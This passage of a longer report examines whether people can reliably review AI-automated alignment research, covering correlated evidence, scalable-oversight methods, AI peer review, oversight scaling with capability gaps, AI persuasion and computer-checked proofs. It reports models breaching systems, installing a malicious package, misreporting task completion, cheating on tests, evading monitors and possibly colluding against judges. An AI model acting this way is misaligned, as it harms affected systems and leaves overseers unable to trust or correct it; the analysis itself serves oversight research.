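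Reviewers cannot find some errors by reading. Models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model may be able to tell from a test's style that an AI system wrote it. Anthropic considers this possible in its own simulations, where an AI auditor writes the messages that supposedly come from people. A reviewer might not notice the clues however long she studied the messages. To check whether the model reacts to them, she could have people rewrite half of the messages and compare how the model behaves, but she would need time to run that experiment.

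### Volume, and arguments that people cannot follow

A larger volume of research contains more mistakes in total, and Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers under pressure to read quickly are more likely to miss them. Extra reviewing hours directly address only the problem of volume, and the number needed soon becomes impractical. When Anthropic searched its records for security incidents in 2026, software flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 77 working years, and the company had Claude do it instead.

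The volume of research matters more once agents design the measures that other agents optimise. A flaw in a measure affects every result that relies on it, so an hour checking the measure protects far more research than an hour checking one result.

Some alignment solutions for systems much smarter than people may rest on arguments that people cannot follow. If an argument uses new concepts, reviewers could learn them given enough time, as physicists learned relativity. More time would not help if the argument rests on patterns that an AI system has absorbed from vast amounts of data, because there would be no chain of reasoning to check. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano expects large parts of AI development to soon become "extremely hard" for people to follow, which would force them to rely on AI to review other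 AI.

Reviewers are likely to miss subtle mistakes in a readable paper because they have no warning that something is wrong. When they cannot follow an argument, they often know it, so they can apply Leike's rule and discard the argument.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Results can also mislead when each paper is sound on its own. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each offer evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of why AI assistants behave like people, and that theory is wrong, then the evidence in all ten is undermined.

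Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Before reading anything, a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the new agent is scheming, so the odds are 9 to 1 that it is not. Each paper's reassuring result is three times as likely if the agent is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, each one multiplies the odds by three:

odds = 9 × 3¹⁰ = 531,441 to 1

The chance of scheming seems to have dropped to about two in a million.

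Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers would look reassuring whether or not the agent was scheming. For simplicity, an agent that is not scheming always produces a reassuring result. A scheming agent does so one time in three per paper if the assumption holds, and every time if it does not. The odds become:

odds = 9 × 1 / (0.8 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.2) ≈ 45 to 1

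The chance of scheming is now about 2.2%, more than 11,000 times the earlier figure, although no result in any of the papers has changed. Even this estimate is generous to the agent. If an agent that is not scheming passed each test only 90% of the time, and a scheming one 30%, the odds against scheming would be about 22 to 1. Ten passes out of ten would then be slight evidence that the tests cannot fail.

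| Reassuring papers | Odds against scheming if independent | Odds with a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 3 | 243 to 1 | 39 to 1 |
| 10 | 531,441 to 1 | 45 to 1 |
| 100 | more than 10⁴⁸ to 1 | 45 to 1 |

When papers share an assumption, it limits how much can be learned from them, however many there are. Automated research is good at producing more papers, so a laboratory could do a hundred times the work and learn almost nothing after the fifth result.

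Reviewers' time helps if they spend it checking the assumption. If they investigated the theory and cut the chance that it was false from 20% to 2%, the odds would rise to about 450 to 1. Spending the same hours rereading the ten papers would leave the odds at 45 to 1.

Reviewers have to know what the papers share. Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of correlation: the agents share weights and training, the human reviewers share biases, and the research process reuses methods and concepts. Some links are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique to look inside a model. Others appear only when a reviewer compares three or more papers together. For example, when two coins are tossed, there are three facts to record: whether the first lands heads, whether the second does, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. With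 150 results, as in one of Chen and colleagues' runs, there are 11,175 pairs and 551,300 sets of three.

The links between results can also change from one generation of agents to the next. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, this would undermine every paper that had assumed it was impossible, all at once. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other fields, such as the diagrams of dependent probabilities that some engineers use in safety cases. To draw one, reviewers have to state which results depend on one another, but the diagram includes only the links that somebody has thought of.

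### What Anthropic's audits missed

Reassuring assessments of AI systems have already been wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

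Anthropic audited the model before release but now admits that its auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tried an exercise that had no solution within the rules and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs.

A team can misread a weak signal, as Anthropic did when it chose which version of Mythos 5 to release. It trained two versions, only one of which had some early training tasks meant to teach it appropriate limits. The version without those tasks did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers removing the tasks a mistake. Reviewers looked at the right evidence and reached a defensible conclusion,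 but the tests did not cover the conditions in which the model would behave badly.

Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. By September, researchers had rerun the model from points midway through the transcript, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and that the company should not have relied solely on what the model said it believed.

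The company's automated monitor made a similar error. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed that reasoning. The people were hurrying to disclose the incidents and the monitor was not, but both accepted the explanation that came with the behaviour. Reviewers of automated research also read explanations written by the agent that did the work, and a short paper that gives a good reason for each choice may make a bad choice harder to notice.

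More time did help Anthropic. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs with internet access, and the company found the fourth incident only in August, while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

The company whose testing failed uses both people and AI for the work, so these failures cannot show whether AI-written alignment research contains more hidden mistakes than human research. They support the earlier premise that careful people can measure proxies for alignment, find nothing alarming, and still be badly wrong about the model.

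### Whether the objections succeed

Bowkis and colleagues concede that human researchers also share errors. Nobody has measured whether AI papers share more errors than human ones, so their comparison rests on argument. The argument is strongest where a single model does everything. Scientists have different teachers and rivals who gain by proving them wrong, but in Chen and colleagues' runs one Claude model both did the research and checked it. A laboratory could use another developer's model as a critic, although two models that learned from much the same text may share some blind spots. The calculation about ten papers applies equally to ten human papers, which is a reason to examine human safety cases for shared assumptions as well.

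Another objection is that reviewers can easily catch most current AI mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many are easy to catch, and note that misaligned models often reveal their intentions in their written reasoning. They cite tests in which companies caught Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claiming to have finished such a task in 29% of samples.

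The number of mistakes that reviewers catch gives little idea of how many they miss. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 mistakes in a set of papers and another finds 15, of which 12 are the same. The first reviewer has found 80% of the mistakes the second found, which suggests that there are 25 in total and that both reviewers missed two. This estimate works only if the two search independently. It also leaves out mistakes that neither reviewer could ever see, and training an AI for reviewers' approval would leave more of those in its papers. What is true of today's typical AI paper is weak evidence about the papers of a later system.

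Reviewers who trust each AI paper less can still become overconfident as the number of papers grows, because the shared assumption limits what all the papers together can prove. In the example of ten papers, a reviewer who let each paper multiply the odds by 1.2 instead of 3 would arrive at about 56 to 1, close to the correct 45 to 1. With 100 papers, the same discount gives odds of about 745 million to 1. General suspicion is useful because it makes a laboratory more likely to learn too little than to believe too much, but reviewers also need to find out what the papers have in common.

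The most serious objection is that developers can learn from failures, as engineers in other fields do. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* quotes the economics blogger Nicholas Decker comparing alignment to aviation safety. He argues that nobody has a grand theory of why aeroplanes crash, that engineers instead test, build in redundancy and patch each problem as it appears, and that they will do the same with AI.

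Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies with a story in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, so he learns to do neither. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him and give them superhuman strength, and they feel safe because he has behaved well so far. The story is a fair warning about patching visible behaviour, but it assumes a captive who already wants to escape. Bowkis and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on such a motive, only on a mistake that stays hidden until the system is powerful.

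Anthropic's experience offers some support for Decker. After the incidents, Anthropic added tests for such behaviour and continued to remove training tasks that rewarded bad habits. In the simulated exercise, its newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, against 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was a simulation, so the company is cautious about what the figures mean for the real world. It still considers it an unsolved problem to reliably find every failure before deployment.

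Anthropic could learn from the failure because it was small and visible. PyPI removed the malicious package in less than an hour, and Claude did not try to hide its actions in any of the four incidents. Aviation engineers have the same advantage, since a crash is obvious and leaves the rest of the fleet intact for them to fix. A more capable system could do irreversible damage within an hour, or hide the failure so that nobody knew to fix it. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano expects better grading and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. Learning from failure is a reasonable plan only as long as a laboratory can show that it would notice and survive its next failure.

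## Whether oversight tools can restore human judgement

Reviewers miss many errors because they don't know where in a paper to look. Scalable oversight methods try to show them by having an AI system examine the research too. The reviewer then judges the AI's criticisms, arguments or partial checks instead of the whole work at once. The best-known methods are AI critics, debate and recursive reward modelling, which are easiest to compare on a single piece of research.

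### Judging one honesty experiment

Suppose an automated researcher tests whether a new model is honest. It has the model act as a sales assistant, gives it a list of the product's defects and promises a reward for every sale. Simulated customers ask 500 questions about the defects. The researcher reports that the model told the truth 97% of the time and concludes that the model stays honest under pressure.

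The experiment has two flaws that a hurried reviewer could miss. The scoring script only checks whether an answer names the defect, so it counts "the battery never overheats" as truthful. Every simulated customer also had the product manual, so any lie would have been easy to catch, and the experiment provides little evidence about lies that nobody can catch.

An AI critic is a model that reads research and points out its flaws. Given the paper, the code and the transcripts, it would list alleged flaws, each with a pointer to the evidence, for the reviewer to check one by one. If the critic quotes the faulty line of code and a transcript in which a lie received full marks, she can confirm the flaw in a minute. Developers can train the critic by rewarding it for criticisms that people confirm.

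The method assumes that a person can tell whether a flaw is real or invented once someone points it out. That is plausible for the scoring script. If the critic also mentions the manuals, the reviewer still has to decide how much they matter. A short list of flaws is also ambiguous, because the experiment may be sound or the critic may have missed something.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems take opposite sides on a question, for example whether an experiment shows that a model is honest. One claims that the scoring is wrong, the other replies that the scoring script checks what each answer means, and the first quotes the line of the script that searches for a keyword. The human judge then has to assess only this disputed point, not the whole experiment. Training rewards the winner, so a debater that lies risks losing if its opponent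 exposes the lie.

For debate to work, the judge must decide the last point correctly, and a false claim must be harder to defend than to expose. The debaters must also really oppose each other, but Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) warn in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues also proposed in 2018, trains AI assistants on small tasks so that they can help people rate larger ones. It uses reward models, which learn to predict how a person would rate a piece of work. Developers can use those predictions to train another system. People first rate work they can judge unaided, such as a script's scoring of an answer. Systems trained on those ratings then help people rate whole experiments, with one assistant reading the code and another sampling transcripts. Those ratings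 train a system that helps people judge larger questions, such as whether twenty experiments together show that a model is honest.

This assumes that the person, helped by her assistants, judges correctly at every level. If the people who first rated scoring scripts had accepted the keyword search, the assistants would have learned to accept it too, and every later rating would have been based on that mistake.

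Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, an inventor of debate, object that the existing proposals expect a single person to judge each small piece clearly and correctly, whereas experts will still disagree about some pieces of alignment research. The question about the manuals is one example. Splitting up the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true of alignment research.

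### Early trials with human judges

The first results with human judges were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), people answered questions about texts they could not see. Two language models that could see the text argued for different answers. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

In the same year, a team at OpenAI trained a critic to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critic caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. But it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms.

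Judges in the two studies had an easier task than a reviewer of alignment research. Khan and colleagues' judges lacked information, but anyone who had read the text could have answered the question. Programmers can often confirm a bug by running the code. But a reviewer of the honesty experiment may have every file and still not know what the result implies for the model's behaviour in other situations.

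Later trials tested tasks closer to research. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised study of about 20,000 peer reviews, in which an AI system commented on reviewers' drafts, for example where a criticism was vague. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that such help can make reviews clearer and easier to act on. But a clear review can still be wrong about the paper, and conference submissions have no answer key to check it against.

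### AI as the reviewer

Some organisations have gone further and let AI write the reviews. For the 2026 AAAI conference, an AI system took less than a day to review all 22,977 papers that had reached full review. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred its reviews to human ones on several points, including technical accuracy.

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard claim that AI peer review now "dominates" human review. They compared AI reviews with reviews from a human service of plausibly high quality, then asked both people and AI systems to pick the better ones. According to the political scientist Musgrave, the AI reviews won on virtually every measure, though not always by much. He estimates that a review from the human service costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, while an AI review costs cents.

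Musgrave thinks the experiment does not support the claim, mainly because the people and systems choosing the better review never saw the papers under review. They could tell which review was more thorough and better organised, but not which was right. Someone comparing two reviews of the honesty experiment without seeing the paper might well prefer eight tidy concerns about sample size and wording to one sentence pointing out that the scoring script counts lies as truth. Musgrave adds that AI systems tend to favour AI-written text, and that King and Worthington did not test whether this explains part of the result.

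Musgrave had Claude Opus 5.5 review King and Worthington's paper, and it raised many of these objections. This slightly supports the paper's praise of AI reviewers, since the model found real weaknesses. He found the exercise useful but still rejects AI review as a substitute for human judgement.

Ho and colleagues avoided the problem of form by testing verdicts, asking whether a model can tell a flawed research plan from a sound one before anyone spends money on the experiments. They took 1,099 plans from papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026 and removed the results. They used the soundness scores that ICLR reviewers had given the full papers as labels, keeping only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed.

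Twelve models approved 74% of the flawed plans on average, and 92% of the sound ones, so approval was very weak evidence that a plan was sound. If half of all plans were flawed, an approved plan would still have a 45% chance of being flawed. Rejection was more informative, since a rejected plan would have a 76% chance of being flawed.

When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject any plan that was not clearly strong, false approvals fell to 20%, but the models recognised only 36% of the sound plans. GPT-5.4, the best of the twelve models under the ordinary instructions, rejected every plan under the strict ones.

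| Instructions | Flawed plans approved | Sound plans approved | Chance that an approved plan is flawed | Chance that a rejected plan is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74% | 92% | 45% | 76% |
| Strict | 20% | 36% | 35% | 56% |

The last two columns assume that half of the plans are flawed. They suggest that a laboratory can use a lenient AI reviewer's rejections to decide where people should look, but that it gains little from counting the reviewer's approvals.

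The conference's reviewers had seen the results of each experiment, which might have influenced their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans from the same text the models had read. The models still approved 65% of the plans that these researchers judged flawed.

GPT-5.4 did react to gross errors. When the team altered 100 sound plans so that the experiment no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It was much less sensitive to subtle flaws. For example, it would probably notice if an honesty experiment measured politeness instead, but it might well approve one in which every customer happened to own a manual.

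Laboratories have released stronger models since this test, and those may do better, though size alone did not help in the one model family where Ho and colleagues varied it. The rejection rate for flawed plans fell from 31% at 2 billion parameters to 19% at 35 billion. They also do not claim to know how well people could do at best on the same task.

Other studies of AI reviewers report similar weaknesses. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that the models missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic used a narrower part of the rating scale than human reviewers. In finance and accounting, *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that the models' scores for originality and significance added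 nothing, even when the models were instructed to weigh a paper's importance. Zou, a researcher interviewed in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*, values AI for finding errors and gaps but considers it limited at judging how much research matters. An overall safety assessment depends heavily on that judgement.

Stricter checking does not by itself produce better research, either. *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, November 2026) reports a test whose predictions and analysis the team had fixed in advance. A very small language model proposed rules for scheduling factory orders or for offloading computing tasks from vehicles, twenty at a time. The team ran the same proposals through three automatic checkers of increasing strictness, then compared how well the chosen rule did on fresh data with how well a rule chosen from random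 proposals did.

They expected the model's advantage over chance to grow as the checker got stricter. It showed no reliable change in the factory problem, and in the vehicle problem it shrank from 0.10 to 0.06 under the strictest checker. The two looser checkers chose the same rule in 199 of the 200 comparisons. A later analysis suggested that mixing the model's proposals with the random ones would have helped more in the factory problem, because a checker can only choose among the candidates it receives.

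The test is weak evidence about human review. The checkers were short programs, and even the strictest rejected only 11% of the deliberately varied test rules in the factory problem. The model was also tiny by current standards. Still, the test illustrates that critics, like the checkers, can reject a bad honesty experiment but cannot supply a good one that nobody has proposed.

### When the overseer is weaker

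These reviewers were judging ordinary research. The plan to automate alignment research also needs oversight to work when the researcher is more capable than its overseer. Engels and colleagues tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the capability gap widens.

They borrowed Elo ratings from chess, which turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If the overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, then

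chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Each model gets two ratings for each kind of game, one as overseer and one as the system trying to escape oversight. Equally rated players each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues compare these ratings with the model's general capability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by people's preferences. In their theory, skill in a game stays flat until a model is able to play at all, then rises linearly with general capability, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps.

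One study had language models of different strengths play four games against each other, fitted lines to the results, and used those lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system's general capability were 400 points higher than its overseer's.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the true side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
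| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

The estimates already allow for the best use of intermediate overseers. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Suppose, for example, that an overseer as capable as its opponent would be 400 points ahead in a game, and that skill on both sides rises one point for each point of general capability. An overseer facing a system 800 points more capable would be 400 points behind in the game and win 9% of the time. With three models in between, spaced 200 points apart, each overseer would be 200 points ahead and win 76% of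 the time. All four checks have to succeed, which would happen 33% of the time.

Nesting more than triples the chance of success, but the chain still fails two times in three. If the total gap doubles to 1,600 points, the best chain has eight checks and succeeds 11% of the time. Each doubling of the gap squares the chance of success, so a laboratory that relies on the method needs each check to be nearly certain to succeed.

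Human reviewers' general capability hardly changes from one generation of models to the next. If they are the first link in a chain of overseers, then as models become more capable, the result depends more on AI overseers later in the chain that nobody has checked directly. In the backdoor game, attackers' skill rose more steeply with capability than overseers' did, which would make the problem worse with each generation. Stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at disguising it.

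All the overseers in the experiment were AI systems, the models misbehaved only because they were instructed to, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. The analysis also treats the checks in a chain as independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real oversight could compound. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a laboratory would fail. Researchers should still be able to use the method of asking, for each oversight tool, whether extra capability helps the checker more than it helps the system under review.

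### A persuasive author

Critics and debaters work by argument, and AI systems have become very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with either an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

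The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

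The debaters matched the AI only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to about 50 words and made it wait a minute and a half before sending each one. Without these limits, it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. Across the conditions, the number of claims predicted how much people changed their views. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

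The team mentions that a misaligned system could try to influence human auditors. Much like these persuaders, an automated researcher writes a long, fluent case for its own conclusion, full of claims, for a reader with little time. In the honesty experiment, twelve pages of well-organised detail might reassure a reviewer enough to outweigh her worry about the single faulty line of code.

The participants, though, were members of the public talking about politics with no code to run, whereas reviewers have their own evidence and a reason to be suspicious. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the topic (5.4 points against 7.0), so expertise probably gives partial protection. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that helps little if a company decides within a week of reading the evidence whether to release a model.

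Debate may resist this better than a single adviser, because both sides can write equally fast and an expert opponent attacks false claims. But Engels and colleagues point out that some conclusions may be easier to argue for than others, whether or not they are true. For example, it is easier to argue that a model behaved well in 500 conversations than to explain why those were the wrong conversations. A laboratory could at least limit how much each side writes, since Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment suggests that much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote.

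### Putting the pieces back together

A reviewer who judges every piece correctly must still combine those judgements. This is straightforward for a deductive argument, since the conclusion holds if every step does. But Bowkis and colleagues note that in a safety assessment the pieces are probabilities, and their errors can be linked.

Suppose a debate or a team of assistants splits the question of whether a model is honest into ten conditions, all of which must hold, and the reviewer correctly gives each a 95% probability. The probability that all ten hold is about 60% if the conditions are independent, but it can be as high as 95% if they tend to fail together and as low as 50% if they tend to fail separately. The reviewer cannot tell from her ten answers which case applies. Dependence between the conditions can also make the evidence look too reassuring, as with the ten papers that shared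 one assumption. Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing protocol handles this satisfactorily.

A laboratory also cannot simply train a better critic for the difficult questions, because a critic trained on people's ratings learns their mistakes. Researchers could instead train it on something checkable, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing tests that would expose a dishonest model. Bowkis and colleagues reply that the quality of the tests limits what such training can achieve. If every existing test resembled the sales experiment, a model could predict all the results perfectly and learn nothing about lies that nobody can catch.

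The critic may also have the same blind spots as the researcher, particularly when both run on the same model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks the signals that AI systems use to improve themselves, with formal proof checkers as the strongest and a model's assessment of its own work as the weakest. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning, and sometimes make an answer worse. Reviewers at AI companies therefore have more reason to trust a critic that can run code or look up a source than one that only rereads the paper.

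People and AI may complement each other as reviewers. The newsletter Scalene (2026) summarises a preprint from May in which AI and human reviewers of statistical work largely found different problems. If that also holds for alignment research, a human reviewer and an AI critic together would catch more problems than either would alone. The finding concerns one specialised field, and it compares AI reviewers with human ones, so it does not show that an AI critic would notice an AI author's mistakes.

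The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment found problems but did not recognise how much they mattered, which a critic also has to do.

### Better reviews or faster ones

Oversight tools can improve the quality of review when a flaw is specific enough for a person to confirm once they see it. The evidence for this is reasonably good and comes mostly from code and reading tests. None of these studies shows that the tools make careful human review faster. AI systems write reviews very quickly, as they did at AAAI, but this speeds up human review only if people read less themselves.

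Suppose a reviewer needs four hours to review the honesty experiment and on average finds 60% of the serious flaws in such work. A critic finds 50%, independently of the reviewer, and its list of a dozen alleged flaws takes two hours to check.

| What the reviewer does | Time | Share of serious flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything herself | 4 hours | 60% |
| Reads everything and checks the critic's list | 6 hours | 80% |
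| Checks only the critic's list | 2 hours | 50% |

In this example, she can review better or faster, but not both. Checking only the list doubles her speed, which in the earlier backlog calculation gave a laboratory just one more doubling period of AI output. It also makes her rely on the critic to list every flaw. The second row is optimistic too, because the two extra hours gain her nothing if the critic finds only flaws she would have found anyway.

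A better critic that found 90% of serious flaws with few false alarms would be faster and more thorough than an unaided reviewer. To confirm that a critic was this good, a laboratory would need to test it on research results whose flaws were already known, and such test sets barely exist for hard-to-supervise work.

The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the trials asked alignment researchers to judge real alignment results with and without a critic or a debate, and none asked anyone to assemble an overall safety assessment with such help. None of them involved a model that misled its judges for reasons of its own, either. In Khan and colleagues' debates, one model argued for a wrong answer, but the researchers had assigned it that side, and a second model argued against it.

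Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would begin to fill the gap. Researchers could give non-experts questions that experts can answer reliably, then measure how much each tool improves the non-experts' answers. They could also have one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, while another team searches for them with AI help. Timing the second team would add almost no work and would show how many hidden errors a reviewer finds per hour with each tool.

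## Reviewing less: proofs, condensed research and samples

AI critics can help people review more in an hour, but agents can still write far more than people have time to read. A laboratory can also reduce the reading by asking its agents for proofs that a computer checks, having them condense their results, or giving reviewers a random sample. Mathematicians have the most experience with computer-checked proofs, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems produced more such proofs for them than anyone could read.

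### What a proof checker guarantees

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that equal spheres can't be packed more densely than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% sure it was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber*. Hales then rewrote the proof so that a computer could check every step, finishing in 2014. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that this version took about 20 years of human work and is 500,000 lines long.

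Lean is now the most popular program of this kind among mathematicians. The author, human or AI, writes a statement and its proof in Lean's own language. A large part of the software translates them into elementary steps, and a small part called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who can confirm that the books balance without knowing the business. Bowkis and colleagues list convincing but false proofs among the errors that current AI models make. A checker catches these however persuasive they are, and whether or not the author is honest.

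People still have to make sure that the computer checked the right thing. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four questions in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it does so without exploiting a bug in Lean.

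Software can check most of this, though it may need a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

A person has to check that the formal statement means what was intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that compiles and looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove it, and someone would soon notice the mistake. A statement that accidentally claims too little is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

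In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, fewer than half of them with any Lean code. It has since retracted three of those without code because of a sign error. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could wrongly assume that the code covers the conjecture.

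Buzzard had no reason to think that the remaining papers would fail his tests, but in November many had not yet gone through them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the new tools but worry about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible, because they think rushing would more likely do lasting damage than good.

Even the statement of a theorem can be long. The start-up Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI system, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof exists, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the proof fail.

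### A proof that nobody had read

The Riemann Hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. He published it only as Lean code, 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files. One person reading a line a minute would need about 145 working years to read the proof, but the statement it proves is much shorter.

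Experts took a day to accept the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The definition of the hypothesis takes one line in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and specialists had vetted it long before. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They reported that dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Sutherland found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to go through the whole proof.

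That checker exists because trust in the kernel had weakened. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers during 2026. Some people wondered whether an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without being told to, but he wrote the checker anyway and formally proved that it cannot accept a false proof.

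People could still review the work despite its volume, because the amount they had to read grew only with the length of the theorem's statement and a computer checked the rest. But this gives confidence only in the theorem. Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said reading a paper should leave you with a deep understanding of why something is true, and that he did not yet have this. Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand every argument in his own proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

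Mathematicians could use a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without understanding it, because the many theorems that assume the hypothesis would then hold unconditionally. But they would need to understand the proof's method to apply it to a new problem. An alignment team could similarly be justified in relying on a proven property of its current model, but unable to prove that property for the next model after switching off the agents that found the proof.

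Working with a proof assistant can narrow this gap. The mathematician Peter Scholze still had doubts about one of his own theorems, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team also simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze described the software as an assistant in finding a way through a jungle. However, people did this work, and it took them time.

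### How little alignment research has a formal statement

Kulkarni (2026) points out in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* that a proof checker can help only with claims that somebody can write in its language. To prove that a model is honest, a laboratory would first have to define honesty for every possible conversation, including what it means for the model to know something. Defining the finite simple groups took thousands of lines, even though mathematicians agree exactly on what they are. Researchers have no such agreement about honesty, and a definition that missed some kinds of lying would make the theorem easier to prove.

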